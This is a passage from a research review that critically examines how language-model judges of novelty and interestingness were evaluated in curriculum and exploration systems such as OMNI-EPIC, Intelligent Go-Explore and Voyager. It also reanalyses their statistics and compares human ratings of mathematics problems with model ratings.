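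Sentence embeddings would not have solved the synonym problem either. A good embedding puts "gather wood" very close to "collect wood", so the filter would very likely have made the same mistake as the language model. Both methods treat tasks as similar when people would see them as meaning the same thing. This is unsurprising, since sentence-embedding networks also learn from text that people wrote.

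The experiment used one game, one embedding model and one clustering algorithm, and the choice of embedding can make a large difference. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) compared novelty estimates for research ideas with experts' scores. The correlations for three off-the-shelf embedding models were 0.157, 0.287 and 0.333. A method that split each idea's embedding into several parts did substantially better than all three and about as well as the language model GPT-5 Mini, but clearly worse than GPT-5.2. A better embedding filter might therefore have closed some of the gap with OMNI. The compound result shows that this novelty filter was worse than a language model's judgments, and gives a plausible reason to expect similar problems with other novelty filters.

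### Language-model judges and embeddings in later work

The nearest later equivalents come from systems that search for good programs. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) had language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. Before running a new program, the system embeds its code and rejects the program if its cosine similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.95. This filter substantially improved results on circle packing. Adding a language model as a judge of novelty helped only marginally, and Lange and colleagues concluded that embedding similarity was already an effective stand-in for novelty.

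I don't think this conflicts with OMNI's result on compound tasks, because ShinkaEvolve consults the judge only about programs that the embedding has already flagged as too similar. The judge can save a program from rejection, but it never evaluates programs that look different to the embedding and aren't worth running, which is the kind of problem compound tasks posed. The marginal gain therefore means that the embedding rarely rejected good programs by mistake, or that rescuing them didn't matter much.

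Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested the same two filters more widely, with 12 versions of a search system on five tasks. Neither filter reliably improved the best solution found. The table shows results for two of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher scores are better for circle packing, and shorter routes are better for the 100-city tour.

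| Filter | Circle packing score | Length of tour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 ± 0.08 | 1,719 ± 16 |
| Embedding, threshold 0.95 | 2.19 ± 0.38 | 1,777 ± 29 |
| Embedding 0.95, plus judge | 2.33 ± 0.23 | 1,744 ± 46 |
| Embedding, threshold 0.8 | 2.34 ± 0.26 | 1,775 ± 17 |
| Embedding 0.8, plus judge | 2.26 ± 0.30 | 1,735 ± 37 |

On the tour, the embedding filter clearly hurt results at both thresholds, and the judge seems to have undone part of the harm. We would expect this if the judge was restoring useful variations that the embedding had rejected, although the intervals with and without the judge overlap. On circle packing, the differences are too noisy to interpret with much confidence, but they don't support the large benefit that Lange and colleagues found on the same problem with a different system.

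The filters are meant to keep the programs diverse, but average diversity barely changed on four of the five tasks (from 0.095 to 0.100 on the tour task, for example), so the filters may have had little chance to help. Diversity rose clearly only on a scheduling task, from 0.02 to 0.06, and the solutions there did not improve. These experiments also measure the progress of a search rather than what a trained agent learns, so they are at best indirect evidence about curricula.

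Tests of agreement with human raters mostly favour language-model judges, provided the model is strong. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions. Three annotators rated how different each of 300 attempts was from the same agent's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 4, which is close to the question OMNI puts to its language model. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the annotators'. The best embedding measure, distance to the nearest earlier attempt, reached 0.637, and a smaller language model reached only 0.544. GPT-5 was also fairly insensitive to its prompt, since removing the examples lowered its correlation only to 0.684. It was far steadier than the judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, perhaps because a detailed rubric and the agent's own history leave less room for interpretation.

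Language models' judgements of novelty fared worse in other comparisons. In *StructSim* (2026), sets of ideas picked by language models got average human novelty ratings between 2.86 and 2.94, while a set picked by a graph-based measure of similarity got 3.21. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from real papers with questions written by language models. Language-model judges preferred the best of GPT-5.5's questions, but an evaluation by human experts cast doubt on that preference. A filter that rewarded embedding distance from the background literature would also have favoured the generated questions, because the real ones lay closer to that literature. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) points out that embedding distances can also mix up content with style.

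Replacing a judge with embeddings to save compute is risky for a curriculum, even where the two agree on average. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a judge and an embedding measure ranked methods of generating text almost identically by novelty, with a correlation of 0.91, but agreed less about individual outputs. A curriculum has to accept or reject individual tasks, so a filter that is accurate on average can still reject the one task the agent needs.

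Bhushan and colleagues also checked whether more novel attempts brought better results. For the AI agents, the correlation between the change in novelty from one attempt to the next and the change in performance was between −0.03 and 0.06, or practically zero. GPT-5 was the best available match for human judgments of novelty, but those judgments were almost unrelated to whether the agent was improving.

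## OMNI-EPIC: when the model that picks tasks also scores the result

In Crafter, OMNI chose from a fixed list of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a foundation model to write each new task and the program that simulates it, which it can in principle do forever. With no fixed list to test agents on, Faldor and colleagues devised other measures. One of them relies on a foundation model's judgment that a task is interesting, and the system uses nearly the same judgment to choose its tasks.

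### How OMNI-EPIC makes a task

The agents control a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, and jump. An archive stores every task with its code and a record of whether an agent learned it. The archive starts with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal.

To make a new task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the five learned tasks and five failed tasks most similar to it. The language model Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task in words. It then writes a Python program that places the objects, moves them, gives out rewards and checks for success. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the code. In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments,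 and the model proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with both.

An agent trains on the new task for 2 million steps, starting as a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task. On the rainbow bridge task, the new agent started from the one that had mastered moving segments, and it succeeded. When an agent fails, a model revises the task once. If the agent fails again, the task is archived as a failure.

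OMNI-EPIC prompts the task generator for a task that is learnable and interesting, defined there as novel, useful according to humans, or creative or surprising. Once the code exists, a different model, GPT-4o, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and classifies it as interesting or not. Agents train only on tasks classified as interesting. The generator is shown only a small part of the archive, so without this check it could easily repeat a task it hadn't been shown.

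The check is lenient because a task passes if it meets any one of five conditions, which include being fun to watch. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, GPT-4o rejected one task, while agents learned 16 and failed 6. If interestingness affected that run, most of the effect probably came from the generator's prompt.

### Taking the request away

The main ablation removes the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skips GPT-4o's check. The generator still receives the archive and must still propose a learnable task. Faldor and colleagues call this version "Learning Progress Only", although it doesn't track success rates over time and relies on the model's guess about what the robot could learn next. Another control keeps the interestingness criterion but removes the archive.

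This ablation is close to the comparison missing from OMNI's AI2-THOR experiment. A foundation model writes the tasks in both versions, but it is asked for interesting tasks in only one of them. The ablation removes the prompt wording and the check together, so it can't show which of them matters.

One measure was the diversity of the archive. Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code, projected the embeddings into two dimensions, divided that space into a 50-by-50 grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. The full system filled more cells than either control (three runs each, reported p < 0.05).

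To save computation, OMNI-EPIC skipped training in these runs and assumed that agents would learn every task it wrote. One of these tasks, "Construction Site Cleanup", requires the robot to pick up fifteen pieces of debris and put them in the right bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. The robot can't pick anything up, and the generator's prompt forbids tasks that require it to. The number of filled cells therefore measures the variety of the tasks the model writes. A model would be expected to write more varied tasks when its prompt asks for novelty, and the result doesn't show whether that variety helps agents learn. In five shorter runs with real training, the full system still tended to fill more cells, but the difference was not always significant.

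### Counting tasks with the judge that chose them

The other measure builds on ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It comes from *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a system that invents obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. A new course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents the run has produced so far, taken together, and if the system eventually solves it. This rule is meant to exclude courses that existing agents can already handle, because they add nothing meaningfully new, and courses that no agent can finish.

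ANNECS gave plausible results in its first trial. An older version of the system could build only a few kinds of obstacle, and its count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. *Enhanced POET* used a much richer description of terrain and was still adding courses when its runs ended at 60,000 iterations.

But a task can be new to every agent and still be dull, like kicking a ball into a goal from a slightly different spot. Faldor and colleagues therefore created ANNECS-OMNI, which adds a third condition for counting a task: a foundation model, shown the tasks that agents have already solved, must judge it interesting. Over five runs of each version with real training, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls, again with p below 0.05.

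Every task OMNI-EPIC's agents train on has already passed a check similar to the one used in the final scoring, while the control's tasks have not. This can inflate OMNI-EPIC's score. Suppose that both the check and the final judge accepted only tasks with bridges. If OMNI-EPIC's agents learned ten tasks, all ten would have bridges, and it would score ten. If the control's agents also learned ten tasks, but only four had bridges, the control would score four. The agents would be equally accomplished, so the gap of six would come entirely from the preference shared by the check and the judge. Any other arbitrary preference they shared could give OMNI-EPIC the same advantage.

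Faldor and colleagues name the models used for each part of the system but not the one that gave this verdict. Using a different model from the one that ran the check would help only somewhat, since both would be answering almost the same question and foundation models learn from much the same text. People would be better judges, especially as models agree only weakly with people about machine-written mathematics problems.

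An appendix gives the results for plain ANNECS, which has no interestingness condition. OMNI-EPIC significantly outperformed both controls on that measure too. Its score was the same under both measures because the judge found all the tasks OMNI-EPIC's agents had learned to be interesting. The circular condition could therefore have widened OMNI-EPIC's lead by lowering the controls' scores, but it didn't create the lead.

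That unanimous approval is not strong evidence about the tasks. In two consecutive tasks from the published run, the robot must push a 2-metre, 5-kilogram cube into a target zone 3 metres in radius, on a square 50 metres wide. The tasks differ in small details, such as where the robot starts. The later one may have been a retry after a failure, which would be a good reason to include it, but few people would call it interestingly new.

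### Why the plain count still leaves room for doubt

The plain ANNECS results are reasonable evidence that asking for interesting tasks led agents to learn more tasks, but it is less clear that interestingness itself caused the gain. The request also covers novelty, and a generator without it may propose more near-copies of tasks that existing agents can already do, which ANNECS excludes as too easy. One of the five conditions in GPT-4o's check is also that the task shouldn't be too easy for the robot. The ablation therefore removes some control over repetition and difficulty, along with any judgment of whether a task is worthwhile. The experiments don't include a version that asks only for novel and learnable tasks, or one that rejects near-copies by embedding distance, either of which would help separate these effects.

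The opposite ablation shows that interestingness alone achieves little. Faldor and colleagues removed every mention of learnability from the generator's prompt but kept the request for interesting tasks. In the run they report, agents learned none of the tasks. The clock in the carpentry shop example fails for the same reason. However, the new prompt also asked for rich environments with many diverse objects and terrains, which would have made the tasks harder anyway.

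The statistics for the diversity result need a correction. The Mann-Whitney test pools the results of two methods, ranks them, and asks how often a random shuffling of the labels would separate the methods at least as sharply. With three runs against three, there are only

$$\binom{6}{3}=20$$

ways to assign the ranks. Even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every control run, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.1. A one-sided test would give 1/20, which is exactly 0.05 and so still not below it.

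The reported figure could have come from a common shortcut that uses a bell curve instead of an exact count. When all three runs in one group rank above all three in the other, the shortcut gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0495 without the usual correction for small samples. Pooling the six control runs into one group would also allow a p-value below 0.05, but that would be a different comparison. Faldor and colleagues found the same pattern with four coarser grids, but they used the same runs, so this adds almost nothing to the sample. The diversity result is suggestive, but its stated significance is too strong for a comparison of three runs with three.

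The ANNECS comparisons don't have this problem. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008. For OMNI-EPIC's lead to reach p < 0.05, it has to score higher in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings of one of its runs with a control run, assuming no ties. That is a consistent lead, but five runs per group are too few to estimate its size with any precision.

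### What fifty people judged

Faldor and colleagues also had 50 participants watch videos of the robot attempting tasks, read the task descriptions, and judge whether the robot had completed each task. Their answers matched those of the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask them whether the tasks were interesting, so the study provides no evidence that the system's notion of interestingness matches people's.

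How well the success check agrees with people matters for ANNECS, which counts a task as solved only if the check passes it. In the published run, the check passed 16 of the 22 tasks that agents trained on. If people passed the same share of videos but chose them at random, they would still agree with the check about 60% of the time. The actual agreement of 72.7% is better than that, but people still disagreed with more than a quarter of the check's results.

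The generated code shows how such disputes can arise. In one task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success check tests only whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drove round the box and bumped into the wall would pass. Errors like this could inflate the count for any version of the system, but they would bias the comparison only if they were more common in one version than another. The study doesn't report the versions separately.

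### Specialists without a shared examination

Each task in OMNI-EPIC has its own specialist agent. Faldor and colleagues state that they offer no evidence that these agents generalise across tasks, and they leave training a single generalist to future work. ANNECS also scores each version on the tasks that version wrote. As in OMNI's AI2-THOR experiment, a version can therefore raise its score by writing easier tasks, as long as they are still hard enough to count.

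The best evidence about learning comes from a comparison that kept the tasks the same. Faldor and colleagues trained agents from scratch on the tasks OMNI-EPIC had generated, with the same 2 million steps per task. These agents learned a median of 36.8% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 31.6 to 53.7), against 63.2% (42.1 to 69.5) for agents that started from earlier specialists. The intervals overlap, and the second group had extra practice from previous tasks. Still, the result suggests that OMNI-EPIC's earlier tasks prepare agents for later ones. It doesn't show that interestingness is the reason, because nobody repeated the experiment with the control's tasks.

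A stronger test would train one generalist agent on OMNI-EPIC's archive and another on the control's, then test both on the same unseen tasks from a third source. Faldor and colleagues say their laboratory lacked the resources to train generalists on a large set of tasks.

### Automated Capability Discovery: more questions for people, but not the crucial one

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used a similar loop to explore what language models can do. A "scientist" model invents tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The subject doesn't learn from the tasks, so the loop doesn't test learning. GPT-4o compares each proposed task with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". In the main experiment, GPT-4o was also both the scientist and the subject, and it judged 1,330 tasks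 interestingly new over 5,000 rounds.

Lu and colleagues recruited people with experience of language models, showed them tasks from this experiment with GPT-4o's answers, and asked four questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction make sense and fit the task's stated purpose? | People judged 92.2% of tasks valid |
| How difficult is the task, on a five-point scale? | Ratings spread over all five levels, with most near the middle |
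| Did the model complete the task? | Agreement with the automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 |
| Did the model's success or failure surprise you? | People marked about 37% of tasks as surprising |

The F1 score combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that people agreed with and the share of people's "success" verdicts that the judge matched. A high F1 score is easy to get when most attempts succeed. If people judged a proportion $s$ of attempts successful, a judge that always returned "success" would score $2s/(1+s)$, which is already 0.86 at $s=0.75$. By the automated count, GPT-4o succeeded on about 88% of its attempts, so the judge may have been little better than one that always returned "success". Agreement was also lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult, where a reliable judge would be most useful.

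Surprise comes closest to interestingness, although raters were asked about the model's result, not the task. Lu and colleagues had hoped to use the answers to find striking examples, but 37% of the results were rated surprising, which was too many for a useful filter. They took this as a sign that people lack a shared idea of what language models should be able to do. The percentage alone can't establish that, because everyone might have picked the same 37%. To show disagreement, several people would have to rate the same task.

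The researchers also prompted the model to predict which results people would find surprising. It sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found surprising. They report no agreement figure, and they ended up picking the examples by hand. This is a reason for caution about OMNI-EPIC's prompts, which list "surprising" as one thing that can make a task interesting.

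None of the four survey questions covered whether a task was interestingly new, although that judgment decided what entered the archive. This omission matters more for another experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist and GPT-4o remained the checker. In that experiment 2,873 tasks passed, more than twice as many as before. Claude may have been the more inventive scientist, but GPT-4o may also have mistaken unusual combinations of words for new ideas. The clusters of accepted tasks include quantum-inspired linguistics, cognition, music and storytelling. Lu and colleagues surveyed people only about the tasks that GPT-4o had written.

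## Intelligent Go-Explore: model choices replaced by random and rule-based ones

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use interestingness scores to choose whole tasks. A model can also judge the situations an agent reaches during a single task. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) built a search method around such judgments, then replaced the model's choices with random ones to measure what each choice contributed.

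### An archive of places to return to

Go-Explore is a family of search methods for problems where rewards are rare. It keeps an archive of states, which are snapshots of a game or puzzle. It repeatedly returns to a promising state, tries some actions from there, and archives any new state worth keeping. The archive keeps the search from losing track of how to reach a good state or straying on the way back to it. Returning is easy in these experiments because the simulator restores the saved state.

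The original Go-Explore relied on handwritten rules. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it picked a state based partly on how often that state had been picked before, acted at random, and kept a state if, for example, the agent had reached a new location or held more keys. Intelligent Go-Explore uses GPT-4 for all three decisions.

1. **The state to return to.** GPT-4 picks the most promising state in the archive, which the prompt defines as likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states.
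2. **The next action.** GPT-4 receives the current state and a list of the actions already tried there.
3. **The discoveries to keep.** GPT-4 decides whether each new state is "interestingly new", meaning novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. In the text games, the method stores every state first, then has GPT-4 delete those that are outdated, exhausted or similar to better ones.

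The third decision is a yes-or-no interestingness score, and the first is close to one. GPT-4's weights never change, so the experiments test learning only in a loose sense, by measuring whether a search finds a solution within a budget.

### Replacing one choice at a time

Lu and colleagues ran their ablations in three environments. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The BabyAI task is to put one object next to another. The Cooking Game is a text adventure in which the player searches 13 rooms for a recipe, prepares up to five ingredients and eats the meal. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals where the ablation study reports them. For comparison, it includes ReAct, an agent that reasons in words before each action but has no archive.

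| Version | Game of 24 (100 problems) | BabyAI (25 runs) | Cooking Game (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 ± 14 | 92 ± 10 |
| Random actions | 68 ± 9 | 24 ± 16 | 0 |
| Random choice of state | 96 ± 3.5 | 48 ± 20 | 76 ± 16 |
| Every state kept | 93 ± 5 | 64 ± 20 | 64 ± 20 |
| All three replaced | 61 ± 9.5 | 4 ± 6 | 0 |
| No list of tried actions | 33 ± 9 | 72 ± 16 | 72 ± 16 |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38 ± 22 | 4 ± 6 | 0 |
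| ReAct | 82 | 48 | 56 |

Of GPT-4's three choices, the choice of action affected performance most in all three settings. Choosing actions at random lowered performance by 32, 60 and 92 percentage points, compared with 4, 36 and 16 for choosing states at random and 7, 20 and 28 for keeping every state.

The losses from those last two changes are uncertain because 25 runs is a small sample. In BabyAI, keeping every state lowered the number of successes from 21 to 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.2 on Fisher's exact test. The same change in the Cooking Game gives about 0.04, and choosing states at random in BabyAI gives about 0.02. None of the six comparisons would be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But success fell in all six, so the two judgments probably do help, though there are too few runs to tell how much.

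In the Game of 24, removing the list of tried actions lowered success more than replacing any of GPT-4's judgments did. Random choices still achieved 61%, but success without the list fell to 33%, presumably because GPT-4 kept returning to the same few ideas. Depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before backing up, eventually overtook ReAct and the other language-model agents except Intelligent Go-Explore, which solved all the problems much sooner.

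The comparison with handwritten rules is the weakest part of the study. Classic Go-Explore, as run here, favoured states with few earlier visits, but it also acted at random. Its scores of 4% and 0% match those of the version with all three choices replaced, so random actions are enough to explain them. Lu and colleagues nevertheless credit the gap partly to the human notion of interestingness in foundation models. To support that, they would have needed GPT-4 to choose the actions while the visit-count rule chose the states. (The interval of ± 22 in the Game of 24 is also more than twice as wide as 100 problems should give, so that figure may come from a smaller sample.)

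A rule might well have closed some of the gap. ShinkaEvolve also picks stored items to build on, in its case programs, and Lange and colleagues found that favouring high-scoring programs beat random search without asking a model which ones were promising. In Coin Collector, a maze game where only Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin, GPT-4 picked rooms with unexplored exits and dropped the exhausted ones. Lu and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which a short program can carry out, but they report no such baseline for this game.

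### Interest or knowledge of the task

The ablations usefully separate choosing an action from choosing a state, but they don't separate interest from knowing how to solve the problem. Suppose a search in the Game of 24 has reached two states, one with 4 and 6 left and one with 5 and 7 left. GPT-4 should return to the first because 4 × 6 = 24, and a person with no interest in the puzzle would make the same choice. Lu and colleagues attribute the method's success in this game to that kind of mathematical intuition.

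This overlap is built into the prompts, which define both "promising" and "interestingly new" partly by relevance to the task. A model could score perfectly on those definitions by estimating the distance to the goal.

Two other effects could make GPT-4's judgments look more valuable than they are. First, GPT-4's input at every step includes its earlier prompts and answers, and in BabyAI and the Cooking Game those answers contain brief reasoning for each choice. Choosing the state at random also removes planning that GPT-4 could have used for later actions. Second, filtering shortens the list of states given to GPT-4. In BabyAI the archive held about 204 states without the filter and 26 with it. Deleting states at random until 26 remained would have tested whether the judgment mattered or only the length of the list.

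The paper also has no version in which GPT-4 chose the actions while both of its other choices were replaced, which would show the combined effect of those two judgments. In the reverse case, with random actions, having GPT-4 choose and filter states raised success from 61% to 68% in the Game of 24 and from 4% to 24% in BabyAI. It made no difference in the Cooking Game, where both versions failed every time, since knowing where to resume is of little use to an agent that can't act sensibly from there.

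Removing ordinary advice about the task had effects of a similar size. The BabyAI prompt included a sentence telling the agent not to repeat actions that have no effect. When Lu and colleagues deleted it, success fell from 84% to 68%. Deleting two tips from the Cooking Game prompt lowered success from 92% to 72%. With the same shortened prompts, ReAct scored 24% on BabyAI and 48% on the Cooking Game, so Intelligent Go-Explore kept its lead.

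One way to separate interest from knowledge is to make the knowledge useless. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, built a game of locked doors in which every object gets a random single letter as its name, so nothing a model has read about keys or machines helps it guess what an object does. An agent can open the doors slowly by hand or work out how to build a machine that supplies keys. They split success into three probabilities and a remainder:

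$$S = C \times R \times E + G$$

Curiosity, $C$, is the chance that the agent collects the right parts. Recognition, $R$, is the chance that it then builds the machine, and efficiency, $E$, is the chance that it wins once it has built it. $G$ covers wins without the machine. Over 180 episodes per model, larger models were generally better at collecting the parts but less likely to then build anything. A single success rate would not have shown this difference. Curiosity here measures only whether the agent collected the right parts, so it isn't an interestingness score. The same renaming could still be applied to a Go-Explore archive, and if a model then chose states better than a random draw, knowledge of the setting could not explain it.

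### Voyager's random curriculum

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 choose tasks for an agent in Minecraft. The prompt included the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible and an instruction that the next task should not be too hard. It also listed the agent's possessions, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 then wrote a program for each task, and the system saved the programs that worked so the agent could reuse them.

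Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's task choices with random draws from a list of 101 items, the count fell by 93%, which would leave about four. GPT-4 still wrote the programs, so the fall came from the choice of tasks.

It is weak evidence about interest, however, because an agent in Minecraft usually needs each tier of tools, from wood to stone to iron to diamond, to reach the next. Wang and colleagues explain the fall by saying that some tasks may be too hard when attempted out of order. The system gives up on a task after four failed rounds, so an agent that drew only impossible tasks would try only 40 in its 160 rounds. OMNI's comparison with uniform sampling had the same problem.

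When GPT-4 sends an agent with a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, the task is feasible because the agent has the right tool, useful because stone makes better tools, and new because it adds an item. Most players would probably find diamonds more interesting, but a curriculum that followed their preference at that point would waste its rounds. The 93% measures the value of all these considerations together, along with GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft. A random draw from the tasks the agent could do next would have been a much more informative control.

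Wang and colleagues did test one hand-designed curriculum, which should avoid most of the ordering problem. It also fell short of GPT-4's, which they attributed to its ignoring the agent's current situation. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. So some of GPT-4's advantage came from adapting to circumstances, which is again a matter of feasibility.

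The item count also measures exactly what the model was prompted to do. Voyager reused its saved programs on four new tasks in a fresh world and succeeded in all three attempts at each. Wang and colleagues report no such test for an agent that had followed the random curriculum, so how much less that agent had learned is unknown.

A later experiment found a much smaller loss from generating tasks randomly. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent to use ordinary software and generates new tasks to match its current ability. In presentation software, the agent scored 40.7 after three rounds of training, against 36.4 when tasks were generated randomly, ignoring its earlier results. The measures differ too much to compare the sizes of the losses directly, and this curriculum adjusts difficulty, so it doesn't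 test interestingness either. But the result does suggest that Voyager's 93% loss was due in large part to Minecraft's tool progression.

### Later comparisons with random choice

GPT-4 is long outdated, and nobody appears to have repeated Lu and colleagues' ablations with a current model. It is therefore unclear whether the performance gap between choosing states with a model and choosing them at random has grown or shrunk, though some later experiments are relevant.

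*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) contains the closest re-implementation of Intelligent Go-Explore, run with GPT-4.1-mini on ten text adventures, three times each. It scored higher than ReAct in six games, tied in two and lost in two. Its largest relative lead was in Deephome, with 71.3 points against 11.0. ReAct had to start every 50-step episode from the beginning, while Intelligent Go-Explore could resume deep inside the game, so the lead may come from being able to return to earlier states at all rather than from the model's choice of state. A version that returned to random states would have settled this, but Kim and Hwang didn't include one. They consider the method's selection criteria ill-defined, and their own system instead estimates what each state has already yielded and what it might still yield. Their system outscored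 Intelligent Go-Explore in seven of the ten games, but it also changed how the agent explores, so the gain may not come from state selection alone.

On unfamiliar problems, a rule-based program could still beat agents built on the models of late 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that maps the states it has visited and tries visually prominent actions first, with no learning. In games whose rules the player has to discover, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. We'd expect this if much of GPT-4's advantage in Minecraft and in kitchens came from prior knowledge of those settings.

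*State2State* (2026) uses random exploration to collect training goals for language-model agents, partly because it needs few resources and partly because a language-model explorer might favour states that resemble human tasks and so reduce variety. The paper argues for this second reason but does not measure the effect. If it is right, a model of interestingness based on human judgement could narrow a search.

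The best evidence about current models comes from *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which models answered questions about real indoor scenes by moving from one photograph to another for up to 40 steps. The same model then answered using photographs collected by a random walk. A model exploring for itself could see only the first image and the latest eight at any time, so Liu and colleagues tested it on the random walk's photographs both with all of them visible and with the same limit.

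| Model | Own exploration | Lead over random walk, all images | Lead over random walk, same memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | +6.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | −6.3 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | +2.0 | +14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | +3.9 | +12.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | −10.4 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | −13.7 | −6.2 |

With equal memory, the four stronger models clearly chose better than chance, while the two weaker ones did about as well as a random walk or worse. If choosing states from an archive works the same way, the gap between model and random choices should have grown as models improved. But these models were looking for the answer to a stated question, so their gains measure purposeful search. Most of the lead also disappeared once the random walk could keep all its images.

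## Mathematics problems rated by people and by twelve language models

OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and Intelligent Go-Explore all relied on a language model's notion of interest without asking people whether they shared it. Mishra and colleagues tested this for mathematics problems in *A Matter of Interest*, first published in November 2025 and later revised to add a study of problems written by language models. The models' average ratings followed people's fairly well on ordinary contest problems, but even the best model's ratings were only weakly related to people's on the machine-written ones. The result on machine-written problems matters more for a system that invents its own tasks.

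### The raters and the problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with college mathematics experience through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Each person read ten problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and how difficult it was on scales from 0 to 100. Participants decided for themselves what "interesting" meant. The researchers asked people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting, so the ratings come from enthusiasts.

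The study used 18 problems, mostly from the American Mathematics Competitions. Sixteen form eight pairs, each with an original and a slightly altered version. In one original, the solver has to find the tenth number Lucius says when he counts backwards from 100 by 7s. The altered version changes "tenth" to "fifth". The other two problems are controls, a tricky pair of equations that should look interesting and "What is 28 + 13?", which should not. Each of 63 people gave ten ratings, for a total of 630, or 35 per problem on average.

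Twelve models received nearly the same instructions and rated each problem many times. They included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, DeepSeek-R1, and several models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

In a second survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each rated four Olympiad problems and ticked reasons for finding them interesting or uninteresting. Everyone rated one problem in common, but most of the others received only one or two ratings. Mishra and colleagues therefore used this survey to compare people's and models' reasons, and used the Prolific ratings to compare scores.

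### Agreement on average ratings

Mishra and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the human ratings of each problem, averaging each model's ratings of the same problem, and computing $R^2$ between each model's averages and people's across the 18 problems. $R^2$ is the square of the correlation $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. An $R^2$ of 0.6 means a straight-line rule based on the model's averages accounts for 60% of the variation in people's averages.

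The twelve models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78. No model could be expected to reach 1, because a different group of thirty-five people would have produced slightly different average ratings. The best score any model could reach, given this noise, is the *noise ceiling*.

Mishra and colleagues estimated how consistent people were by repeatedly splitting each problem's ratings into two random halves and comparing the halves' averages. The mean $R^2$ between the halves was 0.71, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The best model's 0.78 is higher, which seems to suggest that the model predicted people's ratings better than people predict each other's.

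That comparison is too generous to the models. Each half contains only about 17 ratings per problem, so its averages are noisier than the full averages used to judge the models. As *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* explains, a split-half correlation can therefore underestimate the reliability of the full data. The usual remedy is the Spearman-Brown formula, which *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* also applies after splitting its participants in half:

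$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

Mishra and colleagues describe no such correction. An $R^2$ of 0.71 between halves corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, which the formula raises to 0.91. This is the reliability of the full averages, meaning the correlation we would expect between this panel's averages and those of a second panel of the same size.

*Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task* states that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A model with no noise of its own has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with the panel can be at most $\sqrt{0.91}$, which puts the ceiling for its $R^2$ at 0.91. Applying the same correction to the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.84 to 0.97. The best model comes fairly close to this ceiling, and the worst reaches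 about half of it.

The models' own figures are also uncertain, because there are only 18 problems. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.91 for an $R^2$ of 0.78, and from 0.11 to 0.77 for an $R^2$ of 0.48. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the approximation assumes the problems are independent, but 16 of them come in near-identical pairs. The study supports the conclusion that the models broadly agree with people about these problems, but it is a poor basis for ranking the models.

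### How one easy sum can raise a correlation

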